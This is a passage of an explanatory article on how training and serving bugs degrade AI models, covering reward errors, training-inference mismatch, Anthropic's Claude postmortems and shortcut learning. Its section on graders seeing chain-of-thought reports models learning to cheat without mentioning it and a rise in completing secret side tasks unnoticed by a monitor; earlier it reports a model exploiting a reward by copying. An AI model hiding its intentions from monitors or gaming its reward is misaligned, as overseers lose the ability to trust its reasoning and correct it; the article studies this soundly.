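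The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With a similar mechanism, any labeller could have stopped the run.

The same project produced an unwanted result without a bug. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise articles and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy, but didn't tell them to penalise copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers can check a copied sentence quickly. The fine-tuned model became what OpenAI called a "smart copier". Only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in the reference summaries. The researchers judged 29 of 30 summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before fine-tuning.

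The summariser had a mistaken objective and the obscene model had a bug in its code, but both learned to produce whatever earned a high score. Reading the outputs exposes either problem. Checking the score would not have exposed the bug, because a score computed with the reversed sign would have kept improving as the text got worse.

### Two engines, one set of weights

Reinforcement learning, now a standard way to teach language models to reason, introduces a defect that arises from using two programs to run the same model. Usually, a fast inference engine generates the answers, and a training engine then computes the gradients from them. Both use the same weights and, in theory, the same mathematics. But they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

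For one token, the usual measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

δ = log p(training engine) − log p(inference engine)

If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.44 and the inference engine gives it 0.40, δ is about 0.095. δ is zero when the engines agree and 1 when one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one case through an answer to a competition maths problem. After "The problem states", the inference engine wrote "that", while the training engine, with the same weights, would have written a colon and started a new line. The two engines nearly agreed at most positions, and the average gap in a batch was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1.

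A gap between the two engines' probabilities matters because the gradient is an average over answers, and that average is right only if each answer turns up as often as the training engine's probabilities imply. Suppose the training engine gives two possible answers, A and B, a probability of 50% each. If the inference engine writes A 60% of the time, A has too much influence on the update. Developers can correct for this by multiplying A's contribution by 0.5/0.6 and B's by 0.5/0.4, a method called importance sampling. Gaps in log-probability add up over all the tokens in an answer. If the gap averages 0.001 per token in one direction, a 5,000-token answer is about 148 times as probable under one engine as under the other.

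Many things can make reinforcement learning collapse, including poor settings, a badly designed reward or a model that exploits loopholes in the reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the 2026 experiment compared training with vLLM against training with VeXact and kept everything else the same. VeXact is an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It relies on computations that give the same result whatever the batch size.

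With vLLM, the larger model, which had 30 billion weights, improved at first but began to get worse after step 280. Its reward on a separate validation set of maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training remained stable and the validation reward reached 0.534. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, was also much more stable without the mismatch. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run, though both comparisons used maths problems and models much smaller than the leading ones.

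A further experiment with the smaller model used GRPO, a common method that makes several updates from one batch of answers. GRPO needs to know how probable each token was before the updates began. Developers can have the training engine recompute that probability or use the one that the inference engine recorded. Neither choice worked well with vLLM:

- With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. Standard measures of how far the model had moved stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so they gave no early warning.
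- With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4, without a comparably large jump in the loss.

VeXact kept the reward at around 0.93. Training should make tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from poor answers less likely. The mismatch also moved 17.3% of the token probabilities the wrong way in the first ten steps of a test on school maths problems, while none moved the wrong way with VeXact.

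This is an implementation defect because the developers meant to train the model that generates the answers, but the training engine computes gradients for a slightly different one. Reading either engine's code would not reveal the defect, since each engine computes an acceptable approximation of the same network.

### Finer rounding or a better correction?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attributed the mismatch to the number format. The two common 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. BF16 uses more bits for range and can represent numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but its next number after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 stops at about 66,000, but its next number after 1 is 1.00098, so its steps are eight times finer. This makes small differences between the engines less likely to produce different rounded values. Qi and colleagues found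 that changing from BF16 to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and types of model.

The finer format helped because it made the engines agree during training, not because it made the model itself more capable. When Qi and colleagues ran one trained model in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit numbers, its scores on maths tests were similar.

The proposal went against what many engineers had learned a few years earlier. Hugging Face spent several months training a model with 104 billion weights in FP16, called the result a complete failure, and chose BF16 for BLOOM. Numbers that exceed FP16's range become infinite, which can make training fail. Hugging Face accepted BF16's coarse rounding because it considered training "a sort of stumbling walk", in which later steps correct an imprecise one.

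Both choices can be right. Qi and colleagues argue that a model's values have already settled into a safe range by the end of its main training, so reinforcement learning needs precision more than range. A repeated error that favors one direction also accumulates, because later steps correct an error only if it is equally likely to go either way. In the GRPO experiment with recomputed probabilities, the mismatch distorted updates more for tokens from below-average answers than from above-average ones.

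Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL*, a blog post, attributes the failure to an interaction between the precision mismatch and "clipping" in the learning rule, a limit on how much one batch can change a token's probability. (This is different from the gradient clipping in BLOOM.) In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied where the largest gaps come from in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them.

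A mixture-of-experts model either uses an expert for a token or doesn't, so when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make one engine pick the first and the other pick the second. The token then goes through different weights in each engine, and the difference spreads through the later layers. In an ordinary model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found only small gaps between the engines, about what BF16 rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most gaps were also small, but a few were extreme, and these grew with the number of layers in which the engines picked different experts.

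This largely agrees with the 2025 account but complicates it. Rounding can cause a difference between the engines' results, and the choice of experts can then enlarge it. Finer rounding should make such differences rarer, which fits the improvement that Qi and colleagues saw in mixture-of-experts models. But when the engines choose different experts, the resulting difference can be far larger than any rounding error.

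Extreme gaps also make the standard correction dangerous. If a token has a probability of 0.1 in the training engine and 0.001 in the inference engine, importance sampling multiplies its influence by 100, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Developers therefore cap the multiplier. Yu, Zhao and colleagues object that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. They write the multiplier as

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

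where p is the training engine's probability for the token and ε is the disagreement between the engines, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). Suppose e^ε is 3 for two tokens. If p is 0.9, k is 1.2, and if p is 0.1, k is 2.8. A fixed cap of 2 would change only the second token's multiplier, although the engines disagree equally about both.

Their method caps e^ε instead, so the limit on k becomes 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a setting. With λ = 1, the two multipliers in the example become 1.1 and 1.9. On three mixture-of-experts models, it had the highest average score over five maths benchmarks among the corrections they tested.

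The correction had its own rounding problem. For tokens the model was almost certain about, the cap was so close to 1 that the difference was smaller than the precision of the stored probabilities, so the method corrected rounding errors instead of real disagreements. Without a fix, average accuracy dropped from 34.78 to 29.02.

Corrections of this kind don't make the training and inference engines agree. Qi and colleagues point out that they still adjust the weights to suit the training engine, while users get their answers from the inference engine. An exact match avoids that problem but reduces speed somewhat, because the engine can't choose the fastest order of operations for each batch.

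### When the grader could see the reasoning

The fourth error had no visible effect on the model's performance. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or cause harm. This works only if the model has no incentive to hide such intentions. If the reward drops whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, but it may also learn to cheat without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore generally avoids scoring the reasoning during training.

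Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the reward code, which scores the model's work, had access to the model's reasoning, which was supposed to be kept separate from it. The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, doing office work, and solving a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

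An earlier error of the same type had also affected Opus 4.6, exposing the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the larger error had significantly changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. It thought the error had plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In one test, a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the share that succeeded unnoticed rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. This increase can't be attributed to the error, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and Mythos Preview is a much more capable model. To measure the error's effect, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without it.

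Some AI safety researchers argued that repeating the error showed that Anthropic's processes were inadequate, and that it should have checked all its training tasks for the same fault after the first error. They suggested having someone read 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes contain the fault, the chance that 100 random ones all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier error in Opus 4.6, so a rare exposure needs an automatic test. One option is to change the reasoning, leave everything else alone, and see whether the score changes.

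The critics guessed that a few hours of work would have exposed the larger error and that a couple of weeks would have been enough for a lasting safeguard, though they acknowledged they were speculating about how Anthropic works. Anthropic wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models", but it did not think the errors posed significant safety risks in this model.

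One objection was that exposing the reasoning to the reward code may have had no effect. If a task is to fill in a spreadsheet, for example, the code may check only the finished spreadsheet and ignore the reasoning it receives. The reply was that many graders are themselves language models, and developers often ask them to judge general conduct as well as success. Such a grader would probably mark down an answer whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat, even if the grader's instructions mentioned only the task.

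Anthropic's report gives the reply some support, because it says the reasoning reached preference models in some cases. These networks score text according to learned preferences, so anything in the text can affect the score. The report doesn't say how many of the affected episodes used them. The error could therefore have directly affected at most 8% of episodes, and the reasoning may have changed the score in far fewer.

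Besides the accident, other parts of training also influenced the reasoning. Anthropic starts training with examples from earlier Claude models, and some of the models they descend from had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of those examples with tools that could read the reasoning. Even some of the critics suspected that influences like these mattered more than the accidental exposure. Fixing the error alone would therefore not make the written reasoning a reliable guide to what the model intends.

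### Would a serious bug simply stop the system working?

OpenAI's reversed reward started an argument about whether a similar bug in a much more capable system would cause it to fail harmlessly or to pursue the wrong goal skillfully.

People who expect a harmless failure argue that most mistakes make a system less capable, because a capable system needs many parts to work together. A dangerous bug would have to reverse the system's goal and leave everything else working. Even then, developers should see the wrong behaviour and turn the system off long before it could resist, because it can do very little when training starts. One participant in an online discussion estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch with a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed.

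Others answered that a major AI company had already made this mistake and discovered it only after the run ended. Developers have tests, reviews and monitoring, but each sometimes fails, and occasionally they all fail together. Computing time is expensive, so runs continue overnight. A programmer might also introduce the bug late, by changing the meaning of a setting when the system is already capable but still learning. The system could then start working against its original goal without passing through a harmless early stage.

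Training-inference mismatch mostly supports the first view, because it disrupted learning, the rewards fell, and the models got worse at mathematics. BLOOM's error also threatened the model's quality without giving it a new goal. Reversing the sign of GPT-2's whole objective would have produced gibberish, which is useless but easy to recognise.

The bug that actually occurred supports the second view. The reward model, the optimiser and the pull towards natural language all still worked, and only the training goal changed. The bug also weakens the argument that a competent failure needs an unlikely combination of accidents. The output was fluent because two signs had changed, but a single bug changed both, as can happen when parts of a program share code or a sign convention.

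Some bugs in training code damage learning, while others change what the model learns. The harm from bugs that damage learning tends to be limited, because a model that learns badly can do less. Bugs that change what the model learns have no such limit, and better training makes the model more competent at what it wrongly learned. Either kind can go unnoticed for a while. For example, BLOOM's loss looked normal while its copies drifted apart.

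Anthropic's error doesn't fit either prediction. Mythos Preview worked, and nobody has shown that the exposure made it behave harmfully. But the error may have made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting harmful behaviour. A more capable system with the same defect could pass its performance tests while its developers relied on reasoning that had become less informative.

The time before discovery varied widely across these four cases, though four are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. OpenAI's researchers found the reversed reward when the run ended, and BLOOM's engineers found the drifting copies after ten days. Anthropic's larger error affected the training of three models.

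## Why do errors in the serving code escape the tests?

Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, but the software that runs them keeps changing. Engineers rewrite the serving code to speed it up, run it on other chips or add features, and a mistake in any of these changes can make a sound model give bad answers. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when this happened to its Claude models. In both periods, users complained for weeks before the company's own tests reproduced the problem.

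Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in the software that runs Claude on the company's servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later decline to three changes in the product layer, the software between the user and the model. One of those changes contained a bug, and the other two were deliberate decisions that turned out badly.

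### Short requests on the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had separate servers configured for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. A program called a router decides which server handles each request. From August 5, a bug made the router send some ordinary short requests to these long-context servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why those servers handled short requests badly.

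At first the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none gets overloaded. The change happened to send many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

For many users, the problem was worse than these percentages suggest. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. If a router treats each message separately, even a 0.8% misrouting rate gives someone who sends 45 messages about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). But Anthropic's routing was "sticky": follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the message before. One user could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while another noticed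 nothing. The rate also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

### Thai words in English answers

On August 25, while the routing bug was still active, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A change meant to speed up the computation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear at that point in a text. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors.

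Engineers restored the earlier configuration on September 2. This was the shortest-lived of the three bugs, probably because a Thai word in an English sentence is hard to mistake for an ordinary lapse. But a benchmark that checks only the final number in a maths answer would still miss a stray word halfway through. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

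### How the most probable token disappeared

The bug that was hardest to trace had a longer history. When Claude writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving code picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, the code considers only the most probable tokens, taking them in order until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the code should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code sometimes dropped that token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround for this case.

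They later found that the cause was mixed precision, the use of two number formats in one calculation. Claude computes token probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but part of the TPU is built to work in 32 bits. By default, the TPU's compiler, XLA, may therefore convert some operations to 32 bits to save time.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4010. In 32 bits the second is ahead, but BF16 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so in BF16 both round to roughly 0.4004 and the tokens tie. Now suppose one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.4010, and a later step keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability reaches that figure. Neither token does, so the most probable token is dropped. The actual bug was more complicated, because Anthropic splits its models over tens of chips and has to sort the probabilities across them. But there too, operations that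 should have identified the same token as most probable failed to do so because they worked at different precisions.

XLA's documented setting allows this behavior, so this part of the problem was not a compiler bug. The extra precision did harm because only some of the steps had it, although more precision usually helps.

In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the token-selection code to remove the mismatch. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. The new code went live on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) and began to drop the most probable token for a different reason.

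### The fault behind the workaround

The new failures came from an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k largest numbers in a list. Exact sorting is slow on these chips. In *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to find the largest 2% of the values in one part of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. On one type of TPU, the exact method took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the values, and the approximate method took 9 times as long.

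The approximate method divides the list into buckets, keeps the largest number in each bucket, and sorts only those winners. For example, take eight probabilities in four buckets:

| Bucket | Values | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41, 0.02 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.04 |

The three largest values are 0.41, 0.25 and 0.20, but the method returns 0.41, 0.25 and 0.05, because 0.20 shares a bucket with a larger number. More buckets make such collisions rarer. To find an average share r of the true top k, the method needs roughly

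(k − 1) / (1 − r)

buckets, according to a formula that Samaga and colleagues quote from the method's inventors and then improve. For the top 40 tokens and a share of 95%, that comes to 780. For k = 1 the formula gives zero, because the largest number in the whole list always wins its own bucket, however few buckets there are. The method can lose a runner-up by design, but it should never lose the winner. When Anthropic's servers lost the most probable token, the approximation was therefore not to blame, and something in its compiled form had to be broken.

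Anthropic found that the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Programmers call this a heisenbug, a bug that can disappear when someone looks for it. One plausible reason is that compilers merge neighbouring operations into a single piece of machine code. If an engineer adds an instruction to record a value, the compiler may produce different machine code that no longer contains the fault.

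Testing on an ordinary computer would not have revealed the bug either. The approximate operation is part of JAX, a library for numerical programs. According to comments in its source code, only TPUs use the approximate method, and other devices sort the whole list. That probably explains why Anthropic's short program for reproducing the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. Users of Claude Opus 3 had reported problems consistent with the same bug, so the engineers rolled back the code there on September 12. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. They then switched to exact top-k, having found that its performance penalty was no longer prohibitive.

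The engineers' mistake was reasonable, because they had found and repaired a real cause that explained the symptom. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k. While the workaround was in place, a test of the whole system could pass whether or not that operation worked, so months of good results were little evidence that it did. Any patch that corrects a symptom can hide other faults that produce the same symptom.

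Testing the operation by itself could have separated the two faults. Theorem Labs, which develops testing methods based on formal verification, published a demonstration of how its technique would have caught the bug, with tests generated from a high-level specification and without Anthropic's program for reproducing the fault. The demonstration shows that the property was testable, but Theorem Labs already knew which operation to examine. Anthropic's engineers would have had to suspect that operation among the many that run for every token.

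### An hour away from the keyboard

The bug of spring 2026 involved no unusual arithmetic. In Claude Code, the model reads files, runs commands and edits a programming project over many turns. Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation history and sends it back with each new message, so that the model has access to its reasons for earlier changes.

Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so the servers cache recently processed text and delete it after a period without activity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. A user with 900,000 tokens of history who came back after an hour would use up a significant part of their allowance on the next message.

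On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending reasoning in full. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer returned from lunch and sent five messages, the model should have had its reasoning from the previous four by the fifth, but it had only the most recent block. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared.

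Claude kept working, with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed odd choices of tools. Some also complained that their usage allowance was running out too fast, although the change was intended to save tokens. Anthropic thinks the same bug caused this, because the history no longer matched the cached text once reasoning was removed, so the servers had to process it again, which used more tokens.

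The code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of its individual parts, tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Even after complaints arrived, the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10. (An AI reviewer found the bug afterwards, when Anthropic gave it enough of the surrounding code.)

The bug was hard to find partly because the state of the session triggered it, not any particular message. The same request to the same model could work after a 50-minute break and go wrong after a 70-minute one. Testers usually vary their requests but seldom the time between them. An evaluation that opens a new session for each task will never reach the faulty state, however many tasks it contains. Similarly, the approximate top-k fault depended on batch size, and therefore on server load, so an engineer who repeats a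 failed prompt has not necessarily repeated the conditions that made it fail.

In dependable-computing terms, both faults were dormant until the system entered a particular state. A rare state can therefore go untested, just as an unfamiliar photograph can, but the state is harder to notice because it does not appear in the input.

This bug was also masked. An internal experiment with message queues at Anthropic made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore test the public version and still see it working properly.

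A condition that is rare among a company's testers can be common among its heaviest users. Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were ordinary for some customers. On the day after Anthropic's explanation, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, had 11 such sessions open. He had closed dozens more that week and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

### Two decisions that went badly

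The other two changes in 2026 worked as their designers intended. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the added speed worth the lost capability. Users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On April 7, the company reversed the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

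In this case, the tests detected a loss of quality, but the company underestimated how much its users would mind. This was a failure of validation, not verification, because the product met a specification that was wrong.

The second decision concerned the system prompt, the instructions that the product gives the model before the user's first message. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless a task needed more detail. The company tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on April 16.

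During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

A 3% drop in one evaluation out of many is not overwhelming evidence, because the more tests someone runs, the more likely one is to fall by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance less likely. InfoQ also cites a user who believed the length instructions were still in the prompt after the announced reversal, and who reported getting better results by counteracting them. This adds little, because it is one person's experience with home-made corrections.

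The line shortened the text, as intended. It also affected the quality of the code, which nobody intended and Anthropic has not explained. One possibility is that the text between tool calls helps the model as well as the reader, so cutting it removes some of the model's reasoning.

### Small drops in a noisy measurement

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements. Its engineers also try the new version, and a small group of users gets it first. These checks did not catch the three bugs of 2025 in time.

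Anthropic's explanation is partly that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a corrupted token puts a syntax error into a program, Claude may read the resulting error message and correct the line. The test then passes, although a user watching the screen would have seen the mistake and waited for the repair. Correcting errors is a strength here, as it is in most software, but it also removes the evidence that engineers need to find the bug.

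The company also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise can easily hide a bug of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude completes 70% of tasks on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If the router misdirects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls from 70% to 69.92%. At 16%, the rate in the worst hour, it falls to 68.4%. On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. Even the worst hour's drop would be hard to distinguish from chance variation, although the affected users' tasks would fail a third more often than before.

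That calculation assumes that the test requests pass through the faulty router. A benchmark run on a separate copy of the model would not have gone through it. After the 2025 episode, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and named the load-balancing error as the kind of problem this should catch. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

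These measures addressed the software that runs the model. The 2026 bug was in Claude Code, and Anthropic confirmed early on that the layers beneath it were unaffected. Its remedies this time included having more staff use the public version, running a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and releasing some changes more gradually.

### Overlapping faults and confusing complaints

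Engineers can investigate a single fault by looking for what sets the affected users apart from the rest. This was harder from August 25 to September 2, 2025, when three faults were active together, each with different symptoms and affecting different models and platforms at different rates. Anthropic wrote that the reports, taken as a whole, looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

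Repairs are also harder to judge when problems overlap, because complaints can continue after engineers remove one cause. In 2026, Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, but the idle-session bug continued until April 10, and the new length limits arrived on April 16. Anyone following the complaints could have concluded that the first repair had not worked.

Privacy rules also slowed the search in 2025. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

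### What users noticed, and what they doubted

In both periods, users noticed the decline before the tests detected it. They had some advantages over a benchmark because they worked in long sessions on their own projects, used the system in whatever state it was in, and could compare its help with the previous week's. But people often complain about AI products even when there is no bug, and Anthropic said it could not at first distinguish the early reports from normal variation in feedback.

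Some users collected better evidence. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit a project without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later named, although its postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit.

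Other figures are harder to use as evidence of a decline. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That is far larger than the 3% in Anthropic's evaluation, but the two numbers measure different things, and Anthropic's covers only the length limits. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so we can infer almost nothing about a decline from this result.

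In one of Anthropic's first explanations, in early April, Cherny (posting as bcherny on Hacker News) replied to a user's analysis that put the fall in Claude's depth of reasoning at about 67% by late February. Cherny pointed to two deliberate settings, the lower default effort and a feature introduced on February 9 that lets the model decide how long to think. Cherny also warned that Claude Code no longer stored the full reasoning in its local files, which could distort an analysis based on them. The reply did not mention the idle-session bug, which Anthropic disclosed on April 23. None of the three changes in the postmortem can explain any fall by late February, because the earliest dates from March 4.

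Many users suspected Anthropic was short of computing power and was quietly saving it. Nolan reports that some felt "gaslit" after weeks of being told, in effect, that they were using the tool wrongly. In 2025, the company had said it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In 2026, it said it never intentionally degrades its models. It also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes.

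The evidence supports Anthropic's account of the bugs better than the suspicion that it was secretly saving computing power. The idle-session bug made the servers repeat work, which uses more computing power, and a company trying to save it would have little reason to insert Thai words into answers. Anthropic's account of its deliberate changes is more open to doubt. It lowered the default effort knowing that its tests showed slightly weaker results, so its assurance holds only if "models" excludes the settings that most customers use. Commenters also questioned whether it had cleared old reasoning to help users or to cut its own costs. The change could do both, and Anthropic has published nothing that establishes how much each motive counted.

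Anthropic credited users' reports and reproducible examples with finding the faults in 2026. Such reports depend on people reading the model's output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who was worried about Claude Code passing work to a cheaper model. The user pointed out that someone working interactively can see a drop in quality and correct it, but that in an automated pipeline such drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

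## Why do learned weaknesses appear when the inputs change?

A network can work well for months and then start to fail even though nobody has changed its weights or code. This happened to the apple sorter when the packer replaced the lamps. Training had not determined what the network should do under white light, so its behaviour there was left to chance. Every trained network has such gaps, because examples determine its behaviour only in situations that resemble them.

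### Many functions fit the same examples

Suppose a training set contains three examples: the input 0 with the correct output 0, 1 with 1, and 2 with 2. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added term is zero at all three inputs. A test that uses only 0, 1 and 2 cannot distinguish the two functions. But at x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 9, and at x = 10, f gives 10 and g gives 730.

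A neural network has so many weights that many different combinations of their values fit the training data about equally well. Which combination training reaches depends partly on the weights' random starting values and the order of the training examples. The usual test data come from the same sources as the training data, so testing on them doesn't distinguish between these combinations either.

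Among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to find simple ones, which is why networks usually work on photographs that weren't in that data. But the simplest function may not be the one the developers wanted. For example, a network meant to recognise bruises may respond to a yellowish tint instead, because that is simpler.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use.

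One of their examples is an epidemic model without a neural network. Early case counts show only how fast infections grow, which is the rate at which people infect others minus the rate at which they recover. Rates of 0.4 and 0.2 per day produce the same early growth as 0.3 and 0.1, so even exact early counts can't show which pair is right. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second.

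D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies shared code and data and differed only in their random starting point. The researchers then ran stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions, for example by pixelating the photographs. They did the same with copies of a larger model, BiT, which had already learned from about 300 million other images. The spread in the table is the standard deviation among copies, in percentage points.

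| Test photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 spread | BiT accuracy | BiT spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread of their scores was 24 times as wide on pixelated ones. A developer could have learned almost nothing about how well a copy handled pixelation from its ordinary test score. The large drop in average accuracy on pixelated photographs is a separate problem, since it affected all the copies. D'Amour and colleagues also found that models for reading retinal photographs varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

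*PolyPythias* (2025) repeated the first part of this design with language models, comparing fifty pre-training runs of small models, the smallest with 14 million weights, across different random seeds. Training was mostly consistent from seed to seed, with a few outlying runs. This suggests that training is reliable, but the comparison relied on standard benchmarks, and D'Amour's image models also agreed on their standard benchmark.

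### Shortcuts

Underspecification explains why training can end at the wrong function, and that function is often a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it misclassified them, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than appearance, which worked for every training example.

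Researchers still find shortcuts in newer models. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists several that earlier work found in language models, including favoring frequent labels and relying on the order of the prompt or on particular words.

*Chimera* (2025) describes a "knowledge-recall shortcut" in models that answer questions about diagrams, in which the model answers from what it learned in training and bypasses the diagram. For example, a model asked what eats the grass in a food-chain diagram can answer "the rabbit" without using the picture. That answer is right for diagrams in which a rabbit eats the grass, but wrong for one in which only a beetle does.

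### Tokens that training barely touched

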